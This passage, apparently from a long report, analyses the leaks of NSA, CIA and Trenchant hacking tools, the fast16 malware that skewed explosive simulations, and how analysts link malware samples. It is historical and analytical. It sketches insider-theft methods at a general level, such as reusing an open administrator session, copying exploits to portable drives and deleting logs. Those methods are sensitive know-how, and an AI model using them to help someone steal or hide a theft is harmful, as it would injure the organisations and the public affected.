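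Other officials feared an insider like Snowden. James Bamford, who has written several books about the NSA, and the security researcher Matt Suiche both suspected somebody connected with Tailored Access Operations, the agency's hacking unit. An insider could have collected tools, notes and bank files from the internal network, which would explain the variety of the leaked files better than a careless operator does. But prosecutors have not publicly charged anyone with giving the files to the group. And if an insider took everything in 2013, either they or somebody they passed it to waited three years to use it.

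The group's own claims don't establish when the tools were stolen. In May 2017 it said it had three-quarters of the NSA's arsenal and exploits for Windows 10, which came out in 2015. If it did have Windows 10 exploits from the NSA, either the theft continued after 2013 or there was more than one theft. But the group was advertising a monthly subscription at the time, so it had a reason to exaggerate.

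Suspicion of an insider soon fell on Harold Martin, a contractor who had worked in a support role with Tailored Access Operations from 2012 to 2015. Prosecutors accused him of taking about 50 terabytes of NSA data, and in October 2016 the *Washington Post* reported that he was the lead suspect in the Shadow Brokers case. He had the right access during the relevant years, and his collection was easily large enough to include the leaked tools.

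However, the Shadow Brokers kept posting while Martin was in custody. Their messages carried a cryptographic signature that only someone with the group's secret key could have made, so Martin could not have been running the group alone. He may still have been its source, either because he gave it the files or someone stole them from him. In 2019 he pleaded guilty to keeping national defence information, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. His plea did not establish that any of his files had reached the group.

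The files may also have come from the home computer of Nghia Hoang Pho, from which Kaspersky's antivirus collected an archive in 2014. The computer certainly held NSA tools, and Russian intelligence may have obtained them, but nobody has publicly shown that Pho's files match the group's. Kaspersky described source code and debug versions, which sound more like a programmer's work than a kit for operators. A developer would also have had less reason to take home the files about Middle Eastern banks that the group published.

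Many people suspect Russia was behind the Shadow Brokers, partly because the group appeared just as American officials were blaming Russia for hacking US political parties. This would explain who published the files but not how they left the NSA, since Russian intelligence could have got them from a careless operator, a spy or somebody's home computer. Some officials thought Russia had hacked into NSA headquarters. As late as 2019, Dave Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist, said that perhaps only the Russians knew the answer, and that even their involvement was uncertain.

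### The warning to Microsoft

The best-known exploit in the April release was EternalBlue, which attacked the file-sharing service in Windows. The NSA had used it for more than five years, according to a May 2017 *Washington Post* article summarised in Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers leak, NSA reported critical flaw to Microsoft*. Early versions crashed so many targets that staff called the tool "EternalBlueScreen". The crashes were a serious risk because they could lead to discovery, as crashing computers had led VirusBlokAda to Stuxnet. A senior supervisor had to approve each target.

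Officials discussed more than once whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep, but the NSA kept it. One former employee told the *Post* that a target who caught the exploit could have used it to attack the whole US defence department. After the first Shadow Brokers release, in August 2016, the Obama administration debated what to do. A former senior official said that the exploits had by then lost much of their intelligence value, so the administration decided that the NSA would alert the affected companies.

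The *Post* reported that the NSA warned Microsoft after learning that EternalBlue had been stolen, but did not report when it did so. Microsoft's behaviour in early 2017 offers some clues about the timing. On 14 February, the day its monthly updates were due, the company postponed them because of a last-minute problem that "could impact some customers", and the next day it moved them to 14 March (Microsoft, *February 2017 security update release*, 2017). Goodin writes that Microsoft had never cancelled a monthly release before.

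On 14 March 2017, Microsoft issued a set of fixes called MS17-010 for SMBv1, an old version of the system that Windows computers use to share files. The worst of the flaws let attackers run their own code on a computer by sending it specially built messages, according to *MS17-010* (2017). The update stopped EternalBlue and three related exploits, EternalChampion, EternalRomance and EternalSynergy. The Shadow Brokers published all four 31 days later.

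People soon suspected that someone had tipped off Microsoft. The company usually names whoever reports a flaw, but Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) pointed out that MS17-010 credited nobody. When Ars Technica asked, Microsoft would neither confirm nor deny that the NSA was its source. It said it sometimes omits a name because an employee found the flaw or the finder asked for anonymity. In 2020 the NSA took credit for reporting a different Windows flaw, and MIT Technology Review quotes an explanation that the agency had "never permitted attribution" before. A report from the NSA about the MS17-010 flaws would therefore have gone uncredited, though other finders ask for anonymity too.

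On the day of the April release, Microsoft told The Intercept that "other than reporters, no individual or organization has contacted us" about the materials the Shadow Brokers had released. This seemed to rule out a warning from the NSA, but emptywheel saw "wiggle room" in the statement. It would still have been true if the NSA had reported the flaws weeks earlier without mentioning the theft, because the materials had not yet been released.

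In May Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* that the exploits behind the WannaCry ransomware were stolen from the NSA. The account of the warning still rests mainly on the *Post*'s anonymous sources, who are believable because the order of events is hard to explain otherwise. The cancelled February release is weaker evidence, because Microsoft didn't say what had gone wrong and held back all of that month's updates, not just a fix for file sharing.

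### Did the warning come too late?

The NSA's critics mostly objected to how long it had waited to warn companies. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) argued that the agency seemed to have considered telling Microsoft only when it could no longer stop the flaw from becoming public. Fortune (2017) reported that Smith accused the government of "stockpiling" flaws that it couldn't protect, and compared the theft to stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. emptywheel counted 96 days between the January list and the April release, and argued that an agency with such a detailed list should always warn the affected American companies.

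Hackett (2017), in *Microsoft’s Quiet Patching of Shadow Brokers’ NSA Hacks Signals Policy Win*, took a kinder view the day after the April release. Microsoft had fixed the most dangerous flaws before the public saw the exploits, which is what a government warning should achieve. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, gave the NSA credit for telling Microsoft, but he complained that no senior official then told the public how serious this particular flaw was.

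McNerney has a point, since a patch protects only people who install it, and many organisations put off updates that look routine. But attackers can compare a program before and after an update to find the flaw it fixed, and an official public warning would have told them which of the month's updates to study. After the exploits came out in April, this was no longer a reason to stay quiet.

The warning helped, because anyone who had installed the March update was protected from the four newest exploits when they were released. But this was partly luck. The patch came before the release only because the group had tried to sell the Windows tools before giving them away. If it had published them in August 2016, there would have been no fix for EternalBlue on any version of Windows. The NSA was also lucky to get the list, which identified the stolen tools, because an agency gets no such list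 when a thief sells its tools privately.

Buckeye's attacks make the NSA's long silence look worse. The NSA may not have known about them, but its argument for keeping the flaw behind EternalRomance secret assumed that nobody else had it. That assumption was wrong for at least the last year before the patch.

### A list of other countries' malware

For years, researchers exposed more tools by comparing the Shadow Brokers' files with other malware. This is how they recognised Buckeye's and APT31's copies of NSA tools. The files also contained scripts for finding other countries' malware, but these scripts got less attention at first than the exploits.

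An NSA team called Territorial Dispute wrote the scripts. Intelligence sources told The Intercept that the NSA set up the team after hackers, probably Chinese, stole designs for the Joint Strike Fighter from American contractors in 2007. The team was supposed to catch such thefts as they happened. Later it also helped the NSA's own hackers, who used its scripts to check whether another state was already in the computers they had broken into. Another intruder might steal the NSA's tools or, by being careless, get both of them caught.

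The scripts came with instructions for the operators, such as "UNKNOWN – PLEASE PULL BACK" for one file. For other files, the operators had to ask for help, sometimes because the malware was dangerous and sometimes because it was friendly. A former official said the operators weren't told what most of these tools were.

Boldizsár Bencsáth and his colleagues in Hungary spent a year trying to work out whose malware the NSA was looking for. The scripts covered at least 45 state operations, labeled only by number, and the researchers could firmly identify just a few. Number 25 seems to be Dark Hotel, a group that may be South Korean. The NSA was apparently tracking some of its tools in 2011, about three years before security companies discovered them. Number 8 is Stuxnet. A former official said the team added it in 2010, after the worm had begun to spread out of control, and that "there were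 cleanup efforts".

The dump also exposed what the NSA knew about other groups' hacking operations. The scripts checked for only a few signs of each operation, usually two to five. Any intelligence service that recognised its own malware in the scripts learned that the NSA had noticed it and which signs to change.

### fast16 and the nuclear simulations

The scripts came with a list of drivers, including one called fast16 with an instruction beside it for operators to carry on. SentinelLABS identified the malware in 2026 through a separate search for early malware with a built-in engine for Lua, a small programming language. It searched for this feature because several later state toolkits, including Flame, had it. The search turned up the 2005 program whose file path contained the name fast16.

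The driver altered other programs as Windows read them from the disk. It had 101 rules, each describing a piece of code to look for and often what to replace it with. SentinelLABS checked a large collection of software from the period against these rules, and fewer than ten files matched two or more. The best matches were LS-DYNA, PKPM and MOHID, which engineers use to simulate things like car crashes, buildings and water. Because the malware also spread across a network, a scientist who repeated a calculation on a colleague's machine might get the same wrong answer.

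Symantec then worked out what the changes did, in an analysis that The Hacker News (2026) reported in May. Symantec confirmed that the code targeted LS-DYNA and found that it also targeted AUTODYN, another program that can simulate explosions. Much of the code becomes active only in simulations of high explosives, and it starts changing the results when the simulated material is denser than 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and Symantec says it can reach 30 only under the kind of shock that sets off a nuclear weapon.

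Past that point, the malware understated the pressure. In one version, the reduction grew linearly with density and would have reached 99% at 60 grams per cubic centimetre. At 33, the program would have shown about 90% of the true pressure. Such results could have convinced weapon designers that a working design would fail, or that a flawed one would work.

Symantec doesn't know how the users reacted but suspects that some noticed. The rules fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different version of the software, and a group for an older version seems to come after one for a newer version. Perhaps the users saw strange results and went back to the older version, and the attackers then added rules for it. This explanation holds only if the attackers added the rules in order, and Symantec calls the evidence anecdotal.

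The leaked note shows that the NSA knew the fast16 driver by name and saw no danger in it. That would make sense if the driver belonged to the United States or an ally, but the note doesn't prove that the NSA made fast16.

Antiy, SentinelOne's Chinese competitor, praised the technical work but disputed SentinelLABS's claim that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet. Antiy objected that this compares the year programmers built fast16 with the year outsiders discovered Stuxnet, although attackers had already planted an early version of Stuxnet at Natanz in 2007. The objection is sound, and Symantec also puts the gap at about two years. But Antiy was wrong to say that fast16's changes often came only after the fifth or sixth significant digit. Symantec later found that some of them cut values to a tenth.

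Antiy also called the publication "psychological warfare". SentinelOne presented its findings in April 2026, when, by Antiy's account, talks over the Middle East had nearly collapsed and a new American and Israeli war against Iran was possible. Antiy argues that the report was meant to frighten Iran, and that SentinelOne profits from its ties to the US government. SentinelOne may well have a commercial interest in those ties, but Antiy offers no evidence that anyone in government influenced the research or chose the date. Antiy had also quarrelled with SentinelOne before, over a term it uses for American hacking groups. SentinelOne didn't need secret help to make its findings, and Antiy could have made the connection first, because the malware had been on VirusTotal and its name in the Shadow Brokers' files for years.

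## How insiders stole tools in the Vault 7 and Trenchant cases

Nobody has publicly established who gave the Shadow Brokers their files, but two other thefts of hacking tools have ended in convictions. Both thieves were insiders whose employers had trusted them to work with the tools. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, copied the agency's tools in 2016 and sent them to WikiLeaks, which published some of the material as Vault 7. Peter Williams, an executive at the exploit maker Trenchant, began selling his company's exploits to a Russian broker in 2022.

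### A dispute at the CIA

Schulte joined the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence in 2012. Some of the tools he worked on were for operations in which someone with access to the target's network helped the hackers. For a time he also administered one of the servers where the developers built their tools, so he could change other people's permissions on it.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* summarises the evidence from Schulte's trials. In March 2016 the CIA moved him to another branch because of a dispute with a fellow developer. He lost his rights over a project, and in April he used his administrator powers to restore them. His managers noticed, warned him and ordered that another division take over administering the servers.

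But Schulte had already opened an administrator session on one server without telling anyone. Taking away someone's rights doesn't always end their open sessions. On 20 April, after the other developers had left the office, he used this session to restore his privileges, break into the backups and copy the centre's development archives. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. He sent the archives to WikiLeaks from his home computer, and on 5 May he wiped its hard drives.

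WikiLeaks began publishing on 7 March 2017 and had made 26 releases by November, some of them under the name Vault 8. The FBI interviewed Schulte several times that March, searched his apartment, and found a large collection of child sexual abuse images on his computer. He denied having anything to do with the leak.

Prosecutors needed three trials to convict him of everything. In March 2020 a jury found him guilty of contempt of court and of lying to the FBI, but couldn't agree on the main charges, and the judge declared a mistrial on those. A second jury convicted him in July 2022 on eight counts connected with the theft and the leak. A third convicted him in 2023 over the abuse images. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for all of these crimes.

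Joshua Schulte continued to leak after his arrest. In 2018, he used smuggled phones in jail to send a reporter classified information about the CIA's development network.

### What the CIA's task force found

Schulte copied the tools from a network called DevLAN, which had passed the CIA's security certification and met all the agency's requirements for it. But the CIA task force found that security there had become "woefully lax" because the centre had prioritised building cyber weapons over protecting them.

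Nobody monitored what users did on DevLAN, and its servers kept no robust record of it. Users shared administrator passwords. The network had no effective controls on removable media such as USB sticks. Access to most of the sensitive tools was not limited to the people who needed them, and old data stayed available indefinitely.

These weaknesses made one another worse. One person could reach most of the tools because they weren't kept in separate compartments, and could carry them out of the building because there were no controls on removable media. Monitoring might have raised an alarm, but shared passwords would have made even good logs less useful, since an entry under "administrator" doesn't show which person used the account.

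The CIA had also missed warning signs about its own people. Its medical, personnel, security and counterintelligence offices didn't always share what they knew. The agency gave extra security reviews to administrators of its main network, but not to administrators of separate systems like DevLAN or to developers of hacking tools. No single officer was responsible for the security of all these systems, so the task force couldn't hold anyone accountable.

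According to the task force, the CIA didn't realise it had lost anything until WikiLeaks announced it, more than ten months after the theft. But within days of the announcement, anonymous US officials told Reuters they had known of a breach at the CIA since late 2016. Both accounts could be true if the officials worked for other agencies, or knew about a breach but not what the thief had taken. If only one is true, the task force's is more believable. The task force had seven months to investigate, and it gained nothing by making the agency look more ignorant than it was. Officials speaking in the first days of a scandal had an obvious reason to seem well informed.

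### Was Vault 7 a catastrophe?

Prosecutors said the leak had cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars, and a former senior CIA official called it a "digital Pearl Harbor" at the trial. Axios' *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks gets 40 years in prison* (2024), however, called the leaks "largely inconsequential" because most of them were instruction manuals for old hacking tools.

The task force's description of the releases partly supports Axios. By October 2017 WikiLeaks had described 35 tools in detail, but it had published mainly user and training guides, with only limited source code. The material came from two parts of DevLAN, a source code store called Stash and a platform called Confluence where developers shared documents. The task force thought WikiLeaks had all the data from both.

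DevLAN also had a "Gold" folder with the final versions of every tool. The task force judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have it. The folder was better protected than the rest, and its size of several terabytes made it harder to take. WikiLeaks had also published older code from Stash, which would be odd if it had the newer, more usable versions. But the argument about size also counts against the task force's own upper estimate of the theft, 34 terabytes, because that much data would have been even harder to remove.

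Axios is probably right that the published files gave other attackers little they could use. But victims can learn what to look for from a secret tool's manual, which can ruin the tool for its owner. Symantec used the Vault 7 documents to connect the CIA's tools with a hacking group it had been tracking as Longhorn. The centre had failed to prepare what the task force called "mitigation packages", measures ready for use if a tool became public.

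### How Williams sold Trenchant's exploits

Trenchant sells zero-days and other hacking tools to the United States and its closest allies. The defence company L3Harris created it in 2018 by merging two Australian firms, Azimuth Security and Linchpin Labs. Azimuth had built the tool that the FBI used in 2016 to unlock the iPhone of a terrorist in San Bernardino, California.

Williams, an Australian, worked for his country's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s, according to Lawfare. By 2016 he had moved to one of the firms that became Trenchant. The fullest account of what he did next is *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, in journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter, Zero Day.

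In April 2022 Williams set up an anonymous email account under the name John Taylor and contacted Operation Zero, a Russian company that buys and resells exploits. He agreed to sell it an exploit for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. Seven more sales followed, including one for $2 million in December 2023. The contracts were worth more than $4 million to him in total, and he had received about $1.3 million by the time the FBI caught him.

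Trenchant kept its sensitive code on an air-gapped network in Sydney and Washington. Williams copied the exploits from it to a portable hard drive, moved them to his own computer and removed details that pointed to him or the company. According to TechCrunch's *How an ex-L3 Harris Trenchant boss stole and sold cyber exploits*, users needed more than a password to log in, but Williams was a "super user" who could see all the data on the network and the logs of everyone's activity.

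Reports differ on when the thefts ended. The first count in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025) covers April 2022 to June 2025, when Williams delivered the last exploit. TechCrunch puts the end in July 2025.

### The suspect in charge of the inquiry

In October 2024 the FBI warned Trenchant that some of its code had reached a foreign broker. The company confirmed that an unauthorised seller was offering a component of one of its products and opened an internal inquiry. Williams had become general manager that month, so the employee who conducted the inquiry reported to him.

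The inquiry concluded that nobody had broken into the secure network. The only problem it found was that a former employee had connected an air-gapped device to the internet. The inquiry could have found no break-in even without interference from Williams, because a super user who copies files he is allowed to open leaves no sign of one. Trenchant gave its findings in November to the FBI, which was also running its own investigation.

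In February 2025 Trenchant called one of its developers to its London office for what he thought was a team-building exercise. Williams told him by video call that he was suspended on suspicion of working for another firm. Colleagues later told the developer that the company thought he had stolen exploits for the Chrome browser. He denied it, and said he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to any for Chrome. The company fired him anyway. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports the prosecutors' view that Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame for his crimes, though nobody has shown that Williams deliberately framed the man.

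In June 2025, Williams sold the eighth exploit for $500,000, even though he knew that the FBI was investigating. Days later, on 2 July, he met FBI agents voluntarily, and they discussed how someone could have taken code from an air-gapped network without setting off an alarm. He suggested that someone with access could have copied it to a phone or an external drive, as he had done himself.

At a second interview, on 6 August, the agents showed him records of his cryptocurrency payments, copies of his contracts and evidence that he had used anonymous email accounts, and he confessed. How the FBI obtained the contracts is not public. He pleaded guilty that October to two counts of stealing trade secrets, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. Prosecutors did not accuse Trenchant or L3Harris of any wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced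 to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*.

The $35 million loss that prosecutors cited is less certain than it sounds. It began as Williams's own estimate of the value of just two of the eight tools. Prosecutors asked the court to make him repay that sum, but in May 2026 the judge ordered him to pay his former employers $10 million, on top of $1.3 million he already owed under his plea deal, as Zero Day reported. The companies' evidence about their losses is sealed.

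### Two motives and two kinds of theft

| | Vault 7 | Trenchant |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | Programmer | Executive, later general manager |
| Motive, according to prosecutors | Revenge | Money |
| Method | Secret administrator session, used to copy backups | Normal access and a portable drive, used over three years |
| Time until the owner knew | About ten and a half months | About two and a half years |
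| How the owner found out | WikiLeaks announced it | The FBI warned the company |
| What became public | Guides and some source code | None of the tools |

Williams told the court that he had suffered from depression, burnout and money worries. Prosecutors replied that Trenchant had paid him more than $2.25 million during the years he was stealing, and that he had spent over $718,000 on holidays. Both accounts may be partly true. His salary also helped to hide the crime, because a man who earned more than $775,000 in 2024 could buy a $1.5 million house the next year without looking suspicious.

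The different motives help explain why the Trenchant theft took much longer to discover. Someone who wants revenge may want the damage to be seen, while a seller needs the theft to go unnoticed so that he can keep stealing. The FBI also had a suspect within weeks of the Vault 7 release, but in the Trenchant case it confronted Williams ten months after warning the company.

### Why a secret sale is harder to contain

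When a thief publishes stolen tools, the owner at least finds out what it has lost. It can stop using those tools and warn the makers of the software they attack. Security companies can download the files and write rules to detect them. The NSA got this kind of information from the Shadow Brokers' list of January 2017, before the Windows tools were released.

After a secret sale, everyone who knows about the tool has a reason to keep quiet. Operation Zero's contracts, for example, generally promised Williams further payments for as long as the exploits worked. For the eighth exploit, he was to get $300,000 at first and two later payments of $100,000. One contract paid him $10,000 a month for support. Even after a patch, he could earn more by changing an exploit to get around it.

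The buyer can also sell the tool again. Williams noticed that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians, and he still sold the Russians at least one more tool, according to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025). In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*, the US Treasury says Operation Zero sold the stolen tools "to at least one unauthorized user". The Treasury didn't name that user, who may or may not be the South Korean broker. Part of the Coruna iPhone kit may also have come from Trenchant, but no one has connected it in court to Williams's sales.

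Trenchant learned of the leak when a single component turned up for sale, but the component didn't show which other tools were gone or who had them. The surest remedy would have been to report every flaw the thief might have taken, which would have made the tools useless to Trenchant's own customers too. Prosecutors refer to the stolen tools only as Items 1 to 8 and have never said which products the tools attack, so the public can't tell whether anyone has fixed the flaws.

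The United States sanctioned Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, on the day of Williams's sentencing. The U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) adds that Zelenyuk had set up a second company in the United Arab Emirates to do business in Asia and the Middle East. Sanctions can make future sales harder, but they can't recall copies that customers already have.

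A secret sale doesn't necessarily do more harm overall than a public dump. A dump gives the tools to everyone at once, including criminals who attack indiscriminately, as WannaCry showed. A spy agency that has paid millions for an exploit will probably use it sparingly, because each use risks exposing it. But every resale weakens that restraint, because a careful buyer can't be sure that the other buyers will also be careful.

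Williams's lawyer argued that the harm was limited, that the tools were commercial products and not classified, and that Williams had picked those he thought least dangerous. He also said nobody had proved Williams knew they would reach the Russian government. That last point is a weak moral defence because, as the Justice Department pointed out, Operation Zero publicly advertised that it sold to the Russian government. The claim of limited harm can't be checked while the tools remain secret, and no count of victims is public. When prosecutors spoke of "millions", they meant devices that the exploits could have reached.

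### Do air gaps and clearances prevent theft?

An air gap does little to stop an insider who can plug in a drive. Trenchant had an air gap, strong login checks and logs, and Williams still took eight tools over three years. The CIA also kept DevLAN separate from its main network. The prosecutors don't explain in their summary how Schulte got the archives home, but DevLAN had no effective controls on removable media, so a portable drive is the obvious possibility.

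An air gap does shorten the list of suspects. If nobody could have taken the code over the internet, the thief was probably someone with access to the building. But at Trenchant, Williams was both the thief and the person best placed to draw that conclusion.

Dividing up access to tools can limit how much one insider takes. Trenchant seems to have done this, since the fired developer said he couldn't reach the Chrome exploits, but the limits didn't apply to Williams. The CIA's task force recommended dividing up tools, knowledge and people, and monitoring what users do. Both measures would have helped on DevLAN. At Trenchant they would have worked only if someone other than Williams had controlled the logs and run the inquiry.

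A different weakness of security clearances is that people change after they pass the checks. Schulte had worked at the CIA for four years before the dispute that led to the theft. Williams had spent years in Australian intelligence, including time in 2008 and 2009 on a team that vetted products for classified networks. He dated his depression to early 2020, at least four years after he joined the private sector. It is not public whether he held a clearance at Trenchant, so his case is only partial evidence of this weakness. Clearances also failed to stop Nghia Hoang Pho and Harold Martin from taking NSA material home.

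These cases show that air gaps and clearances can't be relied on to prevent theft by insiders. The measures may have prevented other thefts, but nobody can count the employees who would have stolen something if it had been easier. The thefts had nothing to do with how the tools were being used, so an agency already faces this risk from its own staff. Lending its toolkit to a test of an AI company would add to the risk only if more people got copies.

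### A possible third case

A lawsuit filed in July 2026 raises the question of whether an insider can take an exploit without taking any files. Magnet Forensics, a Canadian company, sells Graykey, a tool that police use to unlock iPhones. It is suing Mario Del Gaudio, an engineer who worked there from November 2023 to November 2024, and Paradigm Shift Technology, a rival based in Spain.

On 18 June 2026 Paradigm Shift published an exploit called usbliter8. It attacks the first code that runs when an iPhone with Apple's A12 or A13 chip starts up, and it requires physical access to the phone. Magnet says usbliter8 is in substance the secret capability that Del Gaudio had worked on, according to 9to5Mac's *New lawsuit alleges unpatchable Apple chip exploit was developed using stolen trade secrets* (2026). Paradigm Shift said at the time that it had coordinated the disclosure with Apple.

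On 21 July a judge ordered Paradigm Shift to take down the blog post and the code. She refused to let Magnet search the defendants' computers immediately, and noted that Del Gaudio may simply have remembered how the exploit worked, according to Cult of Mac's *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline*. If so, no air gap or ban on portable drives could have stopped him. The order came 33 days after publication and couldn't remove any copies that other people had already saved.

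The Star's *iPhone hacking firm sues ex-worker over alleged theft of secrets* (2026) reports that Magnet told the court the publication had alerted Apple and might allow a fix. But the vulnerable code is built into the chip, so no software update can remove the flaw from phones that people already own. The clearer damage to Magnet is that rivals now know about the flaw too.

This is still only an allegation. The emergency order doesn't settle whether anyone stole anything, and separate teams sometimes find the same flaw. Graykey is a commercial product from a company with more than 6,000 customers in 100 countries, so it is a poor comparison for a secret state toolkit. Even if Magnet wins, the case would be better evidence of what engineers can take with them in memory than of how governments lose their tools.

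## How one captured file exposes the rest of a toolkit

Schulte and Williams had inside access to whole collections of tools. An outsider often starts with a single file, but that file can lead to others because programmers reuse their own work.

*Linkage* is evidence that two files or operations share an author. Analysts look for it by picking a feature of the captured file that is rare in other software and searching their stored samples for that feature. It may be a stretch of code, an unusual number in an encryption routine, an exploit, or the name of a server or project.

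A feature shared by two files is stronger evidence that they come from the same toolkit when few other files have it. Suppose a company stores ten million files, and a feature appears in all 500 files of one toolkit and in one in 100,000 of the rest. A search for that feature returns the 500 plus about 100 unrelated files. Requiring a second, equally rare feature would probably remove all 100 if the two features were independent, but they may not be, because the same compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) can produce both. These numbers are invented, but analysts face the same problem with real files.

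### Shared code in Regin and Qwerty

On 17 January 2015, *Der Spiegel* published documents from Edward Snowden along with a copy of Qwerty, a program that records what people type. Kaspersky's *Comparing the Regin module 50251 and the “Qwerty” keylogger* found that Qwerty's keyboard driver came from the same source code as one of Regin's plug-ins. Qwerty relied on a second Regin plug-in to intercept keystrokes inside Windows, so it couldn't work without Regin.

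That dependence is better evidence than the similar code. Anyone who captures a file can copy code from it, as APT31 did with EpMe, and two teams may use the same library or contractor. But Qwerty is useless to someone who doesn't have Regin. Kaspersky thought it unlikely that anyone could duplicate so complex a platform without its source code, and concluded that the developers of Qwerty and Regin were the same people or worked together.

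The matching plug-ins had different numbers, perhaps because each organisation using the platform had its own range of numbers. This would fit reports that both the NSA and GCHQ used Regin.

A shared idea is much weaker evidence than shared code. GrayFish, for example, made an encryption key by running a hash function 1,000 times, while Gauss, another spying toolkit, ran a different hash function 10,000 times. Kaspersky found the resemblance striking, but two good programmers could easily have had the same idea independently.

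### An odd number in the Shadow Brokers' files

When the Shadow Brokers released their first files in August 2016, outsiders did not know whether they were genuine. Some contained names that also appeared in Snowden's documents, such as EPIC BANANA and EXTRA BACON. Symantec's *Equation* (2016) pointed out that these names were already public, so they proved nothing about where the files came from.

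Kaspersky's *Rare implementation of RC5/RC6 in ‘ShadowBrokers’ dump connects them to Equation malware* offered better evidence. The Equation Group often used RC5 and RC6, two published encryption methods. Both prepare their keys by repeatedly adding the fixed number 0x9E3779B9. The Equation Group's code subtracted 0x61C88647 instead. The result is the same because the two numbers add up to 2³² and the computer keeps only the last 32 binary digits. Similarly, moving a clock's hour hand forward nine hours is the same as moving it back three.

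Kaspersky had seen this version only in Equation Group malware. It found 347 instances in the Shadow Brokers' free files and concluded with high confidence that the two collections were related.

A reader pointed out in a comment under the article that GCC, a widely used compiler, sometimes replaces an addition with a subtraction because the instruction is shorter. This weakens the argument, since the odd number may reflect the Equation Group's choice of compiler rather than a habit of its programmers. Kaspersky's conclusion still holds up fairly well, because the encryption code matched in other ways, and forging it in hundreds of files would have taken a lot of work.

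The security researcher Caudill noted that Kaspersky's antivirus already detected files the group released in January 2017 as EquationDrug. This was further evidence that the leak was genuine, although a hoaxer could have collected known samples. The working Windows exploits released that April were much harder to explain as a hoax.

### Two zero-days in Fanny and Stuxnet

The Equation Group's Fanny worm used two zero-days in 2008. One was a flaw in how Windows handled shortcuts, which let the worm spread on USB sticks, and the other gave it more control over Windows. Stuxnet used the second flaw in 2009 and the shortcut flaw from March 2010. Kaspersky concluded that the developers of the two worms "are either the same or working closely together".

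A single shared exploit is weak evidence that two tools came from the same group, since hackers buy, steal and capture exploits. Symantec's timeline of Stuxnet shows that an unrelated Trojan called Zlob was already using the shortcut flaw in November 2008. The Equation Group captured an Internet Explorer exploit from the group behind the 2009 Aurora attacks, so an analyst who relied on that exploit alone would have blamed the wrong hackers.

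Two shared zero-days, both used in worms built to cross air gaps, are harder to explain as coincidence, though a contractor could have sold both exploits to separate teams.

### Servers, code names and planted clues

Two implants that report to the same server probably have the same operators if those operators own the server. The link is weaker if the server is a hacked machine, because several groups may have broken into it. A domain can also change owners, as Kaspersky's sinkholes show.

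A code name is useful evidence mainly if it was in the malware before it became public. The name GROK, for example, appeared both in Equation Group malware and in leaked documents about a keylogger. Kaspersky found that the GROK plug-in was a keylogger with many other functions, and this match in function makes the shared name stronger evidence.

Anyone can type a misleading name into a program, but some forgers also copy technical details from another group's files. The makers of Olympic Destroyer, malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics, copied a hidden header from the files of Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Kaspersky spotted the forgery because the header listed older programming tools than those used to build the file.

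### Longhorn and the Vault 7 papers

Symantec first noticed the group it calls Longhorn in 2014, when a Word document with a zero-day exploit infected a target. The group seemed to work from Monday to Friday, and its malware contained the code word SCOOBYSNACK and an abbreviation for the days of the week common in North American universities. Symantec thought these clues pointed to a North American group, but a careful forger could plant all of them.

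The CIA papers that WikiLeaks published in 2017 provided a much stronger test. One listed the dates on which programmers had changed a tool called Fluxwire. Symantec's *Longhorn* compared them with its samples of a Longhorn tool, Corentry:

| Version in the CIA paper | Date in the CIA paper | Date programmers built the Corentry sample | Compiler used for the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0.0 | 23 August 2013 | 23 August 2013 | GCC |
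| 3.1.0 | 20 February 2014 | 21 February 2014 | GCC |
| 3.1.1 | 14 May 2014 | 15 May 2014 | GCC |
| 3.2.1 | 18 August 2014 | 3 September 2014 | GCC |
| 3.3.0 | 25 February 2015 | 25 February 2015 | Microsoft |

The first four samples had the version numbers listed in the paper. The fifth had no version number, but it was built with the Microsoft compiler that Fluxwire adopted that day. Other papers set rules for encryption and for wiping files, and Longhorn's tools followed those rules.

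Malware authors can fake build dates, but to match the CIA's papers, a forger would have needed them long before WikiLeaks published them, because Symantec had already been tracking Longhorn for three years. The match tied the papers to Longhorn's attacks on 40 targets in at least 16 countries.

### What the owner loses

A patch can also stop undiscovered tools that depend on the same flaw. For example, the discovery of Stuxnet exposed the shortcut flaw that Fanny also used.

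But exposed flaws don't always disappear. GrayFish gained deep access to Windows by loading a genuine but flawed driver from CloneCD, a program for copying discs. Researchers found the flaw in 2009, but the driver's digital signature was still valid in February 2015.

Investigators who link a captured file to other tools may also find the owner's implants on other machines, so the owner must decide whether to withdraw from victims who haven't yet noticed the intrusion. Withdrawing gives up access that may have taken years to get, but staying risks having more tools captured.

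Outsiders can't easily tell when an owner has withdrawn a toolkit. In January 2015 Kaspersky's Costin Raiu said the company had found no new Regin infections since mid-2014, according to TechCentral.ie's *Link between NSA and Regin cyberespionage malware becomes clearer* (2015). Mid-2014 was months before the public reports on Regin, so the reports can't have caused the change. The operators may have stopped infecting new victims, or altered Regin enough that Kaspersky no longer recognised it.

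Defenders also learn the method from a captured file. After Kaspersky described how the Equation Group rewrote hard-drive firmware, other security companies knew what to look for, and other hackers learned that it could be done.

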